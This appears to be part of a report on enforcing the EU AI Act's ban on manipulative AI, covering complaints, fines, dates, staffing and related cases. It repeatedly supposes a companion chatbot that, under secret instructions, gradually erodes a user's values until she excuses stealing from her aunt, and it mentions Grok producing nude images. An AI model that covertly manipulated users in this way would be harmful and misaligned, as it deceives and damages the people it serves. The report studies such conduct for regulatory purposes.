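Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants don't have to be users or victims, so Ingrid's aunt could complain about a chatbot she has never used. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't guarantee an investigation or compensation, so the aunt would have to rely on other laws to get her money back.

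The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the suspected breach in detail. They can write in any official EU language. If the AI Office is not responsible for a complaint, it tells the complainant and may, with their consent, forward the complaint to a national authority.

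The detailed description is hard to provide when the manipulation is hidden, because Ingrid cannot describe instructions she has never seen. Secret instructions are more likely to come to light through the Commission's separate, anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to an AI company, because an employee who has read the instructions can describe them.

### How large a fine can be

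The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

The maximum fine rises steeply when a company outgrows the medium-sized category. A company with 249 employees and a turnover of €50 million would normally face at most €3.5 million. Once it has 250 employees and counts as larger, the maximum is €35 million. The Digital Omnibus gave these slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, a lower maximum for other breaches of the Act but not for breaches of Article 5.

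When authorities set a fine, they consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the damage, and the company's precautions and cooperation. They also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an internal email showing intent could increase the fine.

The Digital Omnibus sets a lower maximum, €15 million or 3% of turnover, for fines the AI Office imposes for infringements of "any applicable provision" of the Act. A large developer could argue that this includes Article 5, but the argument should fail because the same paragraph requires the AI Office to apply the rules that set the 7% maximum.

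The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs an investigation or ignores a decision. It has five years to fine a company for a breach, and if the breach is ongoing, the five years start when it ends. A company that manipulates its users gradually therefore can't escape a fine just because it started more than five years ago.

### When the fines became available

Published accounts give different dates. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, says that penalties can apply from 2 August 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement against prohibited practices would begin a year later. The legal text explains the difference. Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, gives different parts of the Act different starting dates:

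1. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities have applied since 2 February 2025.
2. The chapter on penalties, including the fines for breaching Article 5, has applied since 2 August 2025. The only exception concerns fines for providers of general-purpose models.
3. Rules without a date of their own have applied since 2 August 2026. They include most of the chapter on market surveillance, which contains the powers to investigate AI systems and the right to complain.

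The law has allowed fines for prohibited practices since 2 August 2025, but the Act's procedure for investigating a suspected breach began to apply only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's powers to investigate and fine providers of AI systems are in the same chapter and took effect on the same day.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that the rules on enforcing the bans apply only from 2 August 2026. That is right about the procedure, but a country that had already given an authority the necessary powers under national law could arguably have fined a company in the year before that date. The bans were binding throughout that year, and the Commission's Guidelines say that affected people could ask a national court for an injunction.

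### Staff and cases so far

Member states were supposed to choose their authorities by 2 August 2025. In May 2026 the European Commission reported that member states were still doing so, but did not say how many. Each authority also needs staff who can examine an AI system. Until a country has such an authority, the ban applies there but nobody is ready to enforce it against a service like Ingrid's.

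The AI Office has few specialists for its most technical work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The unit is only part of the AI Office, and the article is mainly about the risks of the most advanced models, so the figure doesn't show how many people work on manipulation. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

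A search on 5 December 2026 found no published investigation, decision or court ruling under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). The absence of any is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the investigation procedure had applied for only four months, manipulation is hard to prove, and investigations may be under way in private. The AI Office must publish decisions that find a breach or accept a company's commitments, but the Act does not require it to announce when it opens an investigation.

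### What other laws have achieved

Data protection law has produced the best-known penalty against a companion app. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. The authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, partly because the app could affect the moods of children and emotionally fragile people. But the fine itself had three other grounds:

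- Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data.
- Its privacy notice was inadequate.
- It had no effective age checks, although it said that minors could not use the app.

The authority could establish all of this from the company's documents and the design of the app, without proving that Replika had distorted anyone's decisions. Data protection law might also help in Ingrid's case, because companies must tell people what they use their data for, and a provider that used her messages to make her more lenient about theft would probably not have told her. However, a fine for an incomplete privacy notice would punish the provider for hiding what it did rather than for influencing her.

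The Italian Competition Authority used consumer law to investigate DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI over the risk that their chatbots would generate inaccurate or misleading content. It closed all three cases after accepting commitments from the companies, without imposing penalties or finding that any of them had broken the law. The AI Office can close cases the same way. Commitments may help users sooner than a long legal battle would, but if the first cases under Article 5 end like this, they won't produce a court ruling on what "purposefully manipulative" means.

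In the United States, private lawsuits have put pressure on companion-chatbot companies. In November 2025, after lawsuits and criticism from regulators, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company and Google later settled Megan Garcia's case along with similar claims by other families, on undisclosed terms. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries in these cases.

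All these cases concerned data, accuracy or the safety of young users, and none tested whether a company may gradually change what an adult values.

### The ban on sexual images

The newest ban in Article 5 should be easier to enforce. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The investigation procedure was already in place when this ban began, whereas the ban on manipulation had been in effect for 18 months before the procedure was available.

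The table compares the ban on manipulation with the part of the new ban that protects people from sexual images made without their consent.

| | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Produces realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person |
| Distorted decision | Required | Not required |
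| Likely significant harm | Required | Not required |
| Consent | Helps to show lawful persuasion | Takes the material outside the ban if explicit and freely given |
| Provider's safeguards | Not in the article, but relevant according to the Commission | Part of the legal test, unless the system is meant for such material |

An investigator could test an image generator by uploading a photograph of a clothed volunteer, asking for a nude version, and seeing whether the system makes one without checking for consent. The investigator could then repeat the test with other photographs and wording. Nobody would have to show how the image affected the volunteer, or what she would have done without it.

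One image isn't always enough, however. If the result was unintended, it must also be foreseeable and reproducible, and the safeguards must be inadequate. Under the preamble, safeguards are measured against the state of the art, and experts may disagree about whether they meet it. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. Even so, an authority can answer most of these questions by examining the system and what it produces.

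The ban's first major test could involve Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act after people used Grok to make nude images of women and children (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). That investigation concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service. Because Grok is part of a very large platform, the AI Office could now also examine it under the AI Act. But the preamble to the Digital Omnibus allows officials to use information from one investigation in the other only if the company agrees, so the AI Office might have to collect the same evidence again. It would face the same obstacle with a manipulative chatbot on a social network.

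An investigator can learn much less from a manipulative chatbot's words than from a sexual image. "You did nothing wrong" may comfort Ingrid when she feels guilty about letting her aunt buy lunch, but after months of conversations that excuse dishonesty, it may help persuade her that taking her aunt's savings is acceptable. The investigator could not tell which was happening from that sentence alone.

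Lawmakers could ban particular messages, such as a chatbot's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves. Authorities could test for these much as they test for sexual images. But companies could reword the messages, and a list could hardly include every sympathetic question that might weaken someone's principles. A ban on secretly instructing chatbots to change users' values would be closer to the ban on sexual images, because an instruction is a document and the AI Office can already order the companies it supervises to hand over documents.
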